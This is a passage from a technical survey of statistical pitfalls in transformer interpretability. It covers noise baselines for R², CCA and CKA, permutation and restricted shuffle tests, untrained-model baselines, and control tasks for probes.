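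Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* has the opposite problem because it conditions on every other component that could influence the target. If those components include everything that feeds into the source head, they determine its output, so the true transfer entropy is zero for every pair. Any estimate above zero would then come from limited data or a limited estimator. The sample command uses only 40 prompts, while even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. The procedure keeps only links that recur across many resamples of the data, and the page recommends confirming them by intervention. Neither page reports results.

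*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) avoids the determinism objection by skipping the earlier layer instead of conditioning on it. It compares a later layer's normal update with its update when the earlier layer is skipped, and any difference is a causal effect of skipping that layer.

### Generation steps as time

Two studies from 2026 treat the steps of text generation as time. If the model samples its tokens, each step adds some randomness, so the determinism objection is weaker than it is for depth. Both studies use integrated information decomposition, which divides the information that two components at one step carry about the same components at the next. Redundant information is available from either component alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. In the first section's coin-flip system where $B$ is 1 when $A$ and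 $Z$ differ, the information about $B$ is purely synergistic, since neither $A$ nor $Z$ alone helps predict $B$. Transfer entropy does not separate these parts, because what a source adds to a known variable is the source's unique information plus the synergy between the two.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had models from several families generate 100-token responses to prompts from six task categories. At each step they recorded the length of every attention head's output vector, then applied the decomposition to all pairs of heads. Interactions were mostly synergistic in the middle layers and mostly redundant in the early and late ones. This pattern was absent from randomly initialised networks and emerged gradually as Pythia-1B was trained.

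The length of a vector measures how strongly a head responds, but not the content of its output. Two heads may also vary together because both respond to punctuation or to the stage of the answer, and the decomposition does not condition on the text. The procedure suggests that each network generated its own response. If so, the trained and untrained networks differ in their input as well as their weights, because a random network generates near-random text. Running all the networks on the same text would separate the two effects.

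The interventions are stronger evidence that these heads matter. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied a similar analysis to Qwen3-8B-Base on school mathematics problems. They ranked heads by persistent synergy minus persistent redundancy, and the highest-ranked heads were again concentrated in the middle layers. When they measured only the feed-forward blocks, the change across depth was gradual, but including attention made the middle peak sharper. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy most, removing random heads reduced it moderately, and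 removing the lowest-ranked heads had the least effect.

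## Shuffle tests and the score that noise alone produces

Regression, canonical correlation and Granger-style tests can all produce high scores for two unrelated layers. This baseline score depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the number of tokens. In the simplest case, it can be calculated directly. For real activations, a shuffle test estimates it by randomly changing which source is paired with which target and computing the score again.

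### Two independent layers

Suppose an experimenter records 2,000 tokens from a source and a target that each have 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2. If every number in both is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the true R² and every true canonical correlation are 0.

After centring, a target dimension can vary in $n-1$ directions, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and the $d$ source dimensions span $d$ of them. An unrelated target has on average the same share of its variance in each direction, so unpenalised regression fits

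$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{d}{n-1} = \frac{768}{1999} \approx 0.38$$

of the variance on the tokens used for fitting. On new tokens, the fitted weights only add noise to the prediction. The expected squared error is 1.63 times the target's variance, which makes the held-out R² about −0.63. A ridge penalty chosen on validation data would shrink the weights towards zero and bring the score close to 0.

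CCA is more vulnerable, because it searches both layers for matching directions. With $c = d/n$, the squared canonical correlations of pure noise spread over a range with an upper edge near

$$4c(1-c) = 4 \times 0.384 \times 0.616 \approx 0.946,$$

so the largest canonical correlation is about 0.97. Their mean is about 0.55. If the experimenter puts all 768 of them into the Gaussian formula for mutual information, the result is roughly 260 nats for two layers that share no information at all.

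The same arithmetic for other sample sizes gives the following scores. The last column uses the approximation $d/(n+d)$ for linear CKA.

| Tokens | R², fitting tokens | R², new tokens | Largest canonical correlation | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | −3.34 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
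| 100,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

With 1,536 tokens or fewer, two sets of 768 directions must overlap, so some canonical correlations are exactly 1. Noise alone still produces a largest correlation of 0.17 with 100,000 tokens.

A negative held-out score doesn't prove that the source and target are independent. If the source really explains 20 per cent of the target's variance, unpenalised regression on 2,000 tokens gives an R² of about 0.51 on the fitting tokens and −0.30 on new ones, which is still well above the −0.63 that noise alone would produce.

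### The permutation test

Real activations are not independent normal draws, and there is no convenient formula for the noise level of, say, a median R² after tuning the penalty. A permutation test estimates it by applying the whole analysis to the real activations with random pairings:

1. State the null hypothesis. In the simplest case it is that source and target are independent, so that any pairing of source rows with target rows is as likely as the real one.
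2. Compute the score for the real pairing.
3. Put the target rows in random order and leave the source rows where they are.
4. Run the full procedure on the shuffled data, including the choice of ridge penalty and any selection of dimensions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $B$ times, and count the shuffles $b$ that score at least as high as the real pairing. The p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$.

The added 1 counts the real pairing, which under the null hypothesis is one of $B+1$ equally likely pairings. If three of 199 shuffles beat the real score, the p-value is 4/200 = 0.02. With 199 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/200, however strong the dependence is.

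Step 4 refits the map because a map fitted to the real pairing can score far below chance on shuffled data. Suppose a map has a held-out R² of 0.9, and the experimenter keeps it and shuffles only the test tokens. Its predictions vary almost as much as the target but no longer match it, so the score falls to about −0.9. A map fitted to shuffled data would score much higher than that by chance, and almost any real score would look impressive next to −0.9. Refitting the map but keeping a small penalty that suited the real pairing also lowers the shuffled score, though by less. Refitting takes fairly little compute for ridge regression, because the source rows stay in place and the matrix $X^\top X + \lambda I$ needs factorising only once for each penalty.

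Testing many layer pairs requires a correction for multiple comparisons. A model with 32 layers has 33 states, counting the embedding, and 528 pairs of states. At a threshold of 0.05, about 26 pairs would pass by chance even if all the states were independent. Dividing the threshold by 528 solves this but requires at least 10,559 shuffles, since fewer cannot produce a p-value that small.

Another method needs fewer shuffles. It applies each shuffle to every layer at once and records only the highest score over all pairs. Each real score is then compared with the distribution of these maxima, which a few hundred shuffles are enough to estimate. The method also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, which makes the 528 pairs equivalent to far fewer independent tests. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses it to compare the layers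 of different models.

### Why neighbouring tokens break the test

The p-value is valid if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis, re-pairing the rows leaves the joint distribution of source and target unchanged. The real score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, whichever score is used and however the activations are distributed.

Tokens from running text don't meet this condition. Suppose there are 100 documents of 100 tokens each, and the source and target each have one dimension. In both, half of the variance comes from a value shared by the whole document and half from independent noise at each token. The source and target are independent of each other. Over repeated samples, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of 0.051, about the same as for 390 independent rows. After shuffling all 10,000 rows, the standard deviation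 is only 0.010, because the shuffle scatters each document's rows as if they were independent. A two-sided shuffle test at the nominal 5 per cent level would therefore reject about 70 per cent of the time.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* investigates how far such correlations reach and where they come from. It defines autocorrelation as the average dot product between two activations a given distance apart in the same text, after centring and rescaling. One experiment used a five-layer transformer trained on artificial sentences of 32 tokens, each generated from a binary tree of hidden variables. A variable at the lowest level determines two tokens, one at the next level four, and so on.

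In the third layer of this model, the autocorrelation fell in steps, by a factor of 8.5 between distances of 3 and 4 tokens and by a factor of 24 between 7 and 8. These steps match the points where the model stops encoding a hidden variable. While a variable still helps to predict the coming tokens, the layer encodes it in much the same direction at successive positions, so the activations at those positions correlate. In the fourth layer, the codes expected to persist accounted for 55 to 95 per cent of the autocorrelation.

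The hidden variables of real text are unknown, so for language models the paper used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In five models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, deeper layers had larger autocorrelations, and their features mostly stayed active for longer stretches of text. Removing one persistent feature from the activations reduced the autocorrelation by 3 to 13 per cent, while removing a feature that was active but not persistent reduced it by less than 1 per cent. Part of that difference may be due to the size of the features, since in Gemma 2 9B the persistent features made up about four times as much of an activation's squared length as the control features did.

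Some correlation between positions arises without training. The untrained five-layer model had a positive autocorrelation at every distance, from 0.013 after the first layer to 0.066 after the fourth. Its attention is nearly uniform, so it adds an average of mostly the same earlier tokens to both positions in a pair.

The paper also checked for noise without shuffling. It regressed the activations on all 63 variables of the tree (the 32 tokens and 31 hidden variables) to find each variable's share of the variance. With 262,144 sentences, a variable with no real effect still gets about 31/262,144, or 0.0001, of the unexplained variance. This spurious share is inversely proportional to the number of sentences, while a real share stays the same. The paper therefore reported only shares that changed by less than a factor of 2 between 65,536 and 262,144 sentences, since a share due to noise alone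 would shrink by a factor of 4.

The same check works for an in-sample R², but only if the new rows are independent. In the example with 100 documents, adding more documents would reduce the chance correlation, but taking more tokens from the same documents would hardly change it.

### What each shuffle tests

When samples come in groups, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations, which shuffle rows only within groups or move whole groups together. For activations, restricting the shuffle can also change what the test measures, because any structure the shuffle leaves intact contributes to both the real and shuffled scores and so can't explain a difference between them.

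| What moves | What it destroys | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All target rows, freely | Every link between the layers | Each layer's own set of activations | The layers are independent |
| Target rows within each document | Links between individual tokens | Topic, language and style | The layers share only properties of the document |
| Whole documents, matched position by position | Links specific to a document | Token order in each layer, effects of position | The layers share only effects of position |
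| Each document's target rows, by a circular shift | Alignment of tokens | The document, correlation between neighbours | As within documents, but allowing for correlated neighbours |
| Target rows with the same current token | Links through context | Token identity | The layers share only the identity of the token |

(In a circular shift, all target rows of a document move along by the same random distance, and those that fall off the end return at the start.)

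The choice of shuffle strongly affects the baseline score. Suppose, for example, that source and target are identical, and each is the sum of three independent parts. The document's topic supplies 20 per cent of the variance, the token's identity 50 per cent, and the particular occurrence 30 per cent. Before shuffling, R² is 1. With plenty of data, shuffling rows freely or shuffling whole documents reduces it to 0. Shuffling rows within documents, or circularly shifting them, leaves a correlation of 0.2, so R² is 0.04. Shuffling among occurrences of the same token leaves an R² of 0.25. Shuffling only among occurrences of the same token in the same document leaves 0.49, and only the excess over that baseline is evidence of anything beyond topic and token.

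Shuffling whole documents has the soundest justification, because separate documents are close to independent draws. The documents must be of equal length, which usually means cutting them, and there must be enough of them, since five documents can be paired in only 120 ways.

Matching positions also guards against outliers at the start of a text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that the first token of every sample has an activation ten to a hundred times as long as a typical one. Suppose each text has 100 tokens, and one dimension is raised by 30 at the first token in both layers. If the layers otherwise contain only independent noise of variance 1, their correlation in that dimension is 0.90. Shuffling tokens freely lowers the correlation to about 0, so the layers look strongly related by comparison. Shuffling whole documents keeps first tokens paired with first tokens, so the correlation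 stays at 0.90.

Shuffling within a document separates neighbouring tokens, so the shuffled scores vary too little, as in the 100-document example. A circular shift avoids this by keeping the tokens in order, except where the end wraps around to the start. However, a short shift pairs each token with a close neighbour, whose activation may match nearly as well as the correct one. The minimum shift should therefore exceed the distance over which activations are correlated, which can be long in deep layers. Circular shifting also assumes that the start of a text behaves like the rest, which is a reason to drop the first few tokens.

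The same-token shuffle addresses the token-identity problem from the first section, but it can't move a token that occurs only once. Rows for such tokens keep their true partners and raise the shuffled scores, so the experimenter has to remove them before comparing scores. The shuffle also scatters each document's rows, so its p-values are too small when tokens are correlated. When the source is the embedding and the model adds no position encoding there, all occurrences of a token have identical source rows, so re-pairing them changes nothing and the test correctly detects no information beyond the token's identity.

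*Deep Latents, Long Memory* directly compares two shuffles. In Gemma 2 2B, the average number of consecutive tokens on which a feature stayed active grew from 1.1 at the bottom of the model to 1.8 in deeper layers. After shuffling tokens within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. After shuffling across the whole corpus, it matched the value for features that switch on independently at each token, which is $1/(1-f)$ for a feature active on a fraction $f$ of tokens. With $f$ between 0.03 and 0.07, that is at most 1.08. The small gap between the two shuffles reflects features that are active more often in some texts than in others. The larger gap between 1.8 and 1.3 depends on the order of the tokens.

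The paper also shuffled the activations within each text. This made the autocorrelation equal at all distances but did not remove it in the deeper layers. The remaining autocorrelation came from each text's average activation, and subtracting that average removed it.

A restricted shuffle can also preserve the relationship between two target variables. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four models play 144 two-player games with two actions each. At every layer they fitted one direction that encodes how strongly the payoffs favour an action and another that separates the model's choices. Models tend to choose what the payoffs favour, so these directions would resemble each other even if the layer did not connect incentive with choice. An angle smaller than this tendency alone produces might suggest such a connection.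 The shuffle therefore kept each game's incentive paired with its choice and broke only their link to the activations. Compared with the shuffled results, the angle was unusually small only in later layers of the three dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, showed no sustained alignment.

### Splitting data by document

Held-out data protects against overfitting only if it is independent of the fitting data. Suppose again that all the tokens come from 100 documents, and that half of the target's variance comes from a value shared by every token in a document. The source has 768 dimensions and contains a distinctive pattern for each document, but these patterns are unrelated to the target's values. A linear map can still learn to match each pattern to its document's value, because 100 patterns can be linearly independent in 768 dimensions.

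If the experimenter assigns individual tokens to the fitting and test sets at random, every test token comes from a document that was also used to fit the map, and held-out R² can approach 0.5. If the experimenter holds out whole documents instead, the learned pairs are useless and R² is 0 or lower.

Moving whole documents reveals the leak if the map is refitted each time. The map learns the new pairs of patterns and values as easily as the real ones, so the shuffled scores also approach 0.5. Free shuffling doesn't reveal the leak, because it destroys the association between patterns and values. The shuffled scores are then near 0, which makes 0.5 look highly significant.

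Ferraz and colleagues faced a similar problem, because each of their games appeared in four equivalent forms. They held out whole games when testing their probes and resampled whole games for their confidence intervals. The equivalent for running text is to keep each document whole when splitting, shuffling and resampling the data.

### Width, depth and calibrated similarity

Noise can change conclusions as well as individual scores. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow, even when some process images and others text. Part of the evidence was that the activations of larger language models are more similar to those of vision models. Gröger and colleagues show that two features of model size inflate such similarity scores.

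One is width. For independent layers with uncorrelated dimensions of variance 1, the expected sum of squares of the sample cross-covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S_{XY}\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

with $S_{XY}$ divided by $n-1$. Each of the $d_x d_y$ entries has a true value of 0, but a sample estimate that misses it by about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. The errors are small and numerous, and squaring stops them from cancelling. For linear CKA, the result is a noise level that grows in proportion to $d/n$ as long as that ratio is small.

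Linear CKA can also be inflated when two representations really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, if the representations share a fixed part of their signal and the number of samples stays the same, linear CKA approaches 1 as width increases. With a true CKA of 0.25 and eight times as many dimensions as samples, the expected estimate would be about 0.92.

Deeper models can get higher scores from noise alone because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the noise in each pair's score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs exceeds the mean by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$. In simulations with pure noise, the highest CKA was systematically larger for models with 128 layers than for models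 with 2.

The correction starts with a permutation test. Combine the real score with the $K$ shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value below which 95 per cent of them lie as the threshold $\tau$. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

The calibrated score is 0 for any raw score within the usual range of noise and 1 for perfect similarity. This correction can reverse a ranking. Two narrow models with a raw score of 0.45 and a noise threshold of 0.28 get a calibrated score of 0.24, while two wide models with a raw score of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.70 get only 0.17.

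When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the score from each shuffle has to be one too. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score gave results that still grew with depth. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. In their simulations, the false positive rate was at most 5 per cent. For CKA, the calibrated scores closely matched those from an existing correction derived only for CKA.

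CCA and its variants behave differently from CKA because whitening removes the scale on which the CKA argument depends. For pure noise, the mean canonical correlation peaked when there were about as many dimensions as samples, then declined in proportion to $n/d$. The mean presumably declines because, past the peak, at most $n-1$ correlations are nonzero, all equal to 1, and they are averaged over $d$ dimensions. PWCCA rose towards its maximum and stayed there once dimensions outnumbered samples.

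SVCCA scores changed little with width, because the tested version begins by reducing each layer to a small, fixed number of directions. The original rule of keeping 99 per cent of the variance would offer less protection against the effect of width, because it discards very little when noise varies equally in all directions.

Gröger and colleagues revisited the hypothesis by comparing 204 combinations of language and vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens, so every row was a separate example and it is reasonable to assume the rows are exchangeable. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 combinations.

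| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, corrected for sample bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, best fit by rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per item) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure is the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its expected score from noise alone is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the width. This measure kept its trend, while the measures of overall geometry lost much or all of theirs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. They also found no convergence on the exact distances between close items. A version of CKA that responds only to very close items gave raw scores near 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero.

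The paper's claim that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size is somewhat stronger than the table supports, since a correlation of 0.45 remains for linear CKA. The version of CKA in the second row already corrects for width, yet its raw scores still rose with capability, which suggests that picking the best layer accounted for a good part of the trend.

### A separate null for each layer

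All layers of a transformer's residual stream have the same width, so width can't make one pair of layers within a model look more similar than another. The shape of the activations can. If $v_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective number of directions is

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

This equals $d$ when all directions vary equally and approaches 1 when one of them dominates.

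*Deep Latents, Long Memory* used a version of $r$ that compares two positions and found values of 250 to 460 in the first four layers of its small transformer, but only 6 to 25 in the fifth. The sampling noise in the autocorrelation is $1/\sqrt{rP}$ for $P$ sentences, so with the same data it is about three to nine times as large in the fifth layer as in the others. A threshold estimated in the third layer would let through many false positives in the fifth.

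The same applies to the angle between two fitted directions. If the directions are random but follow the variances of the layer, their cosine has a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{r}$, or 0.05 for $r = 460$ and 0.4 for $r = 6$. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be unusual at $r = 460$ but ordinary at $r = 6$. This is a good reason to compare each layer's angle with a reference for that layer, as Ferraz and colleagues do.

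For linear CKA, the average noise level changes in the opposite direction. It is roughly $r/(n+r)$ when both layers have the same $r$, so with 2,000 tokens it is 0.19 for $r = 460$ and 0.003 for $r = 6$. Whether concentrated layers have higher or lower nulls therefore depends on the measure.

When activations are normally distributed, the score that noise alone produces in unpenalised regression and CCA depends only on the numbers of dimensions and tokens. In ridge regression, it also depends on how each layer's variance is distributed, because the penalty suppresses directions with little variance and so leaves some layers with fewer usable predictors than others.

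Unequal null distributions also cause a problem when every layer pair is compared with the highest shuffled score. Pairs with noisy scores produce most of the maxima, so a real effect in a quieter pair may never exceed them. Subtracting the mean of each pair's shuffled scores and dividing by their standard deviation makes the pairs comparable. However, the standardised values are harder to read as effect sizes, and Gröger and colleagues found that they can behave oddly when the shuffled scores are skewed.

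### Dependence without a source

All 204 combinations of language and vision models were still significant at the 5 per cent level in a permutation test, and most had the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles can give. This was also true of the measures whose trend had weakened or disappeared. Some dependence was expected, because each pair of models had processed matching images and texts.

Two layers of one transformer are even more certain to pass, because they process the same tokens and the residual stream connects them. With enough text, free shuffling will reject independence for almost every pair of layers, whether or not the model has learned anything. The test also does not show which layer influences the other.

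Restricted shuffles narrow down the possible sources of a score by holding properties such as topic, position or token identity fixed while moving rows. They cannot hold copying by the residual stream fixed, because any shuffle that separates a token's source row from its target row also separates the copy from the original.

Shuffling also can't isolate similarity that comes from the architecture. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This is surprising because both outputs are functions of the same input, so they are statistically dependent. With enough samples, a shuffle test should detect that dependence even in untrained networks.

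## Untrained models as a baseline

A dependence between layers that passes every shuffle test may still come from the architecture rather than from training, because the layers of a transformer with random weights can also be predicted from one another. The untrained baseline is the score the same measurement gives on such a network.

### Setting up the comparison

The untrained model needs the same architecture and tokenizer as the trained one, and the experimenter runs the same texts through both and holds out the same documents. The ridge penalty should be chosen separately for each model, because their activations can differ greatly in scale. Suppose a layer has a variance of 100 per dimension in the trained model and 0.01 in the untrained one, and λ = 100 works well for the trained model. With 10,000 tokens, the sum of squares along a direction is 1,000,000 in the trained model but only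 100 in the untrained one. The penalty barely changes the regression weights for the trained model but halves them for the untrained one. A target that the untrained source could predict perfectly without the penalty would then have an R² of only 0.75, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the shortfall to the lack of training.

A baseline needs several untrained networks, because each has structure of its own and a pattern found in one may be specific to its random seed. Li (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that untrained transformers predict some tokens with probabilities orders of magnitude higher than others, even on random input. Li traces this to the activations aligning along a direction that depends only on the random weights. *Perturbation* (2026) computed a table of transfer between items for each of seven untrained copies of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT.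 The tables had no detectable pattern in common, and randomly rearranging their columns gave a higher average correlation than their original order did 72 per cent of the time.

The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs in a dead salmon. It proposes a significance test that uses the permutation test's formula but replaces the shuffles with re-initialised networks. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

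### Which weights to randomise

| Version of the model | What it shares with the trained model besides the architecture | What a difference in scores can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as at the start of training | Nothing learned | Anything that training changed, including the scale of the weights |
| Random weights with each matrix's trained mean and variance | Scale of the weights | How training arranged the weights |
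| Trained embeddings, random blocks | What the embeddings encode about tokens | What the blocks learned |
| Weights trained on shuffled text | Token frequencies and, roughly, the scale of the weights | Structure that the shuffle destroyed |

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used the first two versions, and a variant of the second that keeps the trained embeddings, in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On several measures of sparse autoencoders, the versions with matched weight scales were closer to the trained model than the version with starting weights was. Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the size of the weights. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) varies that size by changing the standard deviation of the random weights in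 the blocks, which is 0.02 by default, while keeping the trained embeddings and final normalisation.

*The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as an alternative that takes little compute. This is useless for most of the measures in the earlier sections, because rotating either layer's activations doesn't change pooled ridge R², canonical correlations or linear CKA.

### Why the difference is not a clean subtraction

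Subtracting the untrained model's R² from the trained model's is not a reliable measure of what was learned, because the difference can have the wrong sign. Suppose the layer update makes up 20 per cent of the new state's variance in the trained model, and half of that is predictable. In the untrained model, the update makes up 1 per cent and is completely unpredictable. The residual stream copies the rest of the state, so R² for the full state is 0.90 in the trained model and 0.99 in the untrained one. The difference is −0.09, even though training made the update far more predictable.

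Using the update as the target removes this problem, but the trained and untrained models can still differ in their effective number of directions, which affects ridge regression, CKA and the noise level of both. The regression scores of the two models also come from different prediction problems, because each network produces its own target. A part-of-speech probe, by contrast, predicts the same labels from both models.

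*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) gives a similar warning about its random transformers, run with three seeds. Randomising the weights also changed the networks' behaviour, so the controls "do not isolate architecture alone". It seems best to report the trained and untrained scores for every layer, not only the difference between them.

### The missing baseline for feed-forward blocks

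Whipp defines a feed-forward block's linear recoverability as the pooled R² of the block's least-squares map. It ranges from 0.22 to 0.996 across the 36 blocks of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. The preprint's subtitle describes this property as learned, not architectural, but Whipp did not measure any untrained networks.

The evidence for the claim is the difference between the second blocks of GPT-2 (0.95) and Pythia-160m (0.45), two trained models of the same size that both use the nonlinear function GELU. Replacing that block with a linear map raises perplexity by 1.1 points in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. Size and GELU can't explain the difference, but the rest of the architecture might, because Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel and GPT-2 runs them one after the other.

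Sampling noise is unlikely to explain so large a contrast. When Whipp cross-validated on contiguous stretches of text, the standard deviation of R² was 0.024 on average and 0.062 at most. The estimates for some blocks are less certain than these figures imply, though. GPT-2's eleventh block scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.43 in different runs. Whipp also tested whether products of pairs of inputs account for the nonlinear remainder. Adding a small layer of these products to the linear map raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median block and by 0.13 at most.

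A rough value for the untrained baseline follows from the GELU function, which multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + z\left(\Phi(z) - \tfrac12\right).$$

The first term is linear. The second has the same value for $z$ and $-z$, so it is uncorrelated with $z$ if $z$ is normal with mean zero, and a linear map can't predict it. After normalisation, the block's input has 768 numbers with a variance of 1. If the random weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, then $z$ has a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{768} \approx 0.55$. The linear term then has a variance of 0.077 and the other term 0.018, so

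$$R^2 = \frac{0.077}{0.077 + 0.018} \approx 0.81.$$

The block's second random matrix adds up many such outputs, which on average leaves the ratio unchanged. An untrained GPT-2 should therefore score about 0.81 in every block, as long as its normalised inputs roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The trained GPT-2 scores lower than this in ten of its twelve blocks and higher in the other two. This result supports Whipp's claim better than the comparison with Pythia does, although someone should confirm the 0.81 figure on real untrained networks.

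The baseline is sensitive to the scale of the random weights. By the same arithmetic, weights a tenth as large would give an untrained score of 0.996, and nearly every trained block would look nonlinear by comparison.

Whether training appears to make a block more or less linear also depends on how R² is summarized. The output dimensions of an untrained block are all statistically alike, so their median R² is about 0.81, like the pooled score. Training raised the pooled score of GPT-2's third block from 0.81 to 0.996 but lowered the median from about 0.81 to 0.16.

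### Results that random networks reproduce

*The Dead Salmons* applied its test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Probes on every trained layer did better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so this is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.
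- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. Much of the information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.
- **Latitude and longitude of places, in Pythia-160m.** Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings. Ridge regression on the embeddings of place names had an R² of about 0.45, which random blocks reduced to 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

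The gap of 25 standard deviations is a poor measure of how much the layers added, because random networks vary so little that even a small gain is many standard deviations. Most of the geographical information was in the embeddings before any layer ran.

Sparse autoencoders give similar results. Heap and colleagues fitted them to trained and random Pythia models, had a language model describe each feature, and scored how well the description identified the tokens that activate it. The scores were often close for trained and random models, particularly the larger ones, and were near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred. In random models, features at every layer responded to one or a few tokens, while in the trained model, features in later layers responded to more tokens. The high scores for random models may therefore largely reflect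 token identity.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores on a randomly initialized GPT-2, but the features did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained from another seed.

Other measurements separate trained from untrained models more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the untrained ones 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings, which random projections preserve. It used only one seed. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) tracked how attention propagates tokens through the layers and found that only the untrained models spread influence almost evenly over tokens.

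### Models trained on shuffled text

A random network has not learned how often each token occurs, and its weights have not grown to their trained scale. A model trained on shuffled text is closer to the real model in both respects.

In 2026, one researcher used this control in seven domains, including Othello games, Bach's music, routes through cities, flight data, mazes and web-server logs. The researcher trained very small transformers, with 0.27 to 13 million parameters, on the real sequences, on sequences with the tokens shuffled within each one, and on sequences with the tokens shuffled across the whole collection. Shuffling within sequences preserves which tokens occur together, while shuffling across the collection preserves only how often each token occurs.

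For flight data, activation patching could change the phase of flight that the model acted on. The effect was 0.47 when the model was trained on real data, 0.31 when the training data was shuffled within flights, and 0.00 when it was shuffled globally. Much of the effect therefore required the model to learn only which readings occur in the same flight.

The city routes show why the embedding needs its own baseline. Probes recovered the current grid cell with accuracy 0.51 to 0.55 higher than in an untrained model, while training on globally shuffled routes gave an advantage of only 0.01. Both comparisons suggest that the model built a map of the city, but they don't separate what the layers contributed from what was already in the embedding table. The embedding table accounted for about 0.74 of a total patching effect of 0.94, which leaves about 0.20 for the layers to add. Embeddings can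 pick up location from co-occurrence because nearby places appear in the same routes.

The researcher also tested the hypothesis that activations encode a property only if the model needs it to predict the next token. Before training on two of the domains, the researcher published predictions that two unneeded properties would score no more than 0.10 above the untrained model. Both predictions failed:

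- The starting cell of a maze scored 0.20 in the trained model and 0.05 in the untrained one, a gap of 0.15.
- The number of large responses so far in a web session had a gap of 0.29, and still 0.22 after a control for position.

After the maze result, the researcher suggested that the architecture carries early tokens forward whether or not the model needs them. But the untrained model has the same architecture, and the gap already accounts for its score, so training must have strengthened the effect. The suggestion also doesn't explain the result for the count of responses, which the model has to build up over many tokens. These results come from one person's work on toy models and may not apply to language models. Training a language model on shuffled text would take as much compute as the original training.

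### Control tasks

A control task keeps the trained model but changes the labels the probe has to predict. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and tested them on ELMo, a recurrent language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

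| Probe | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

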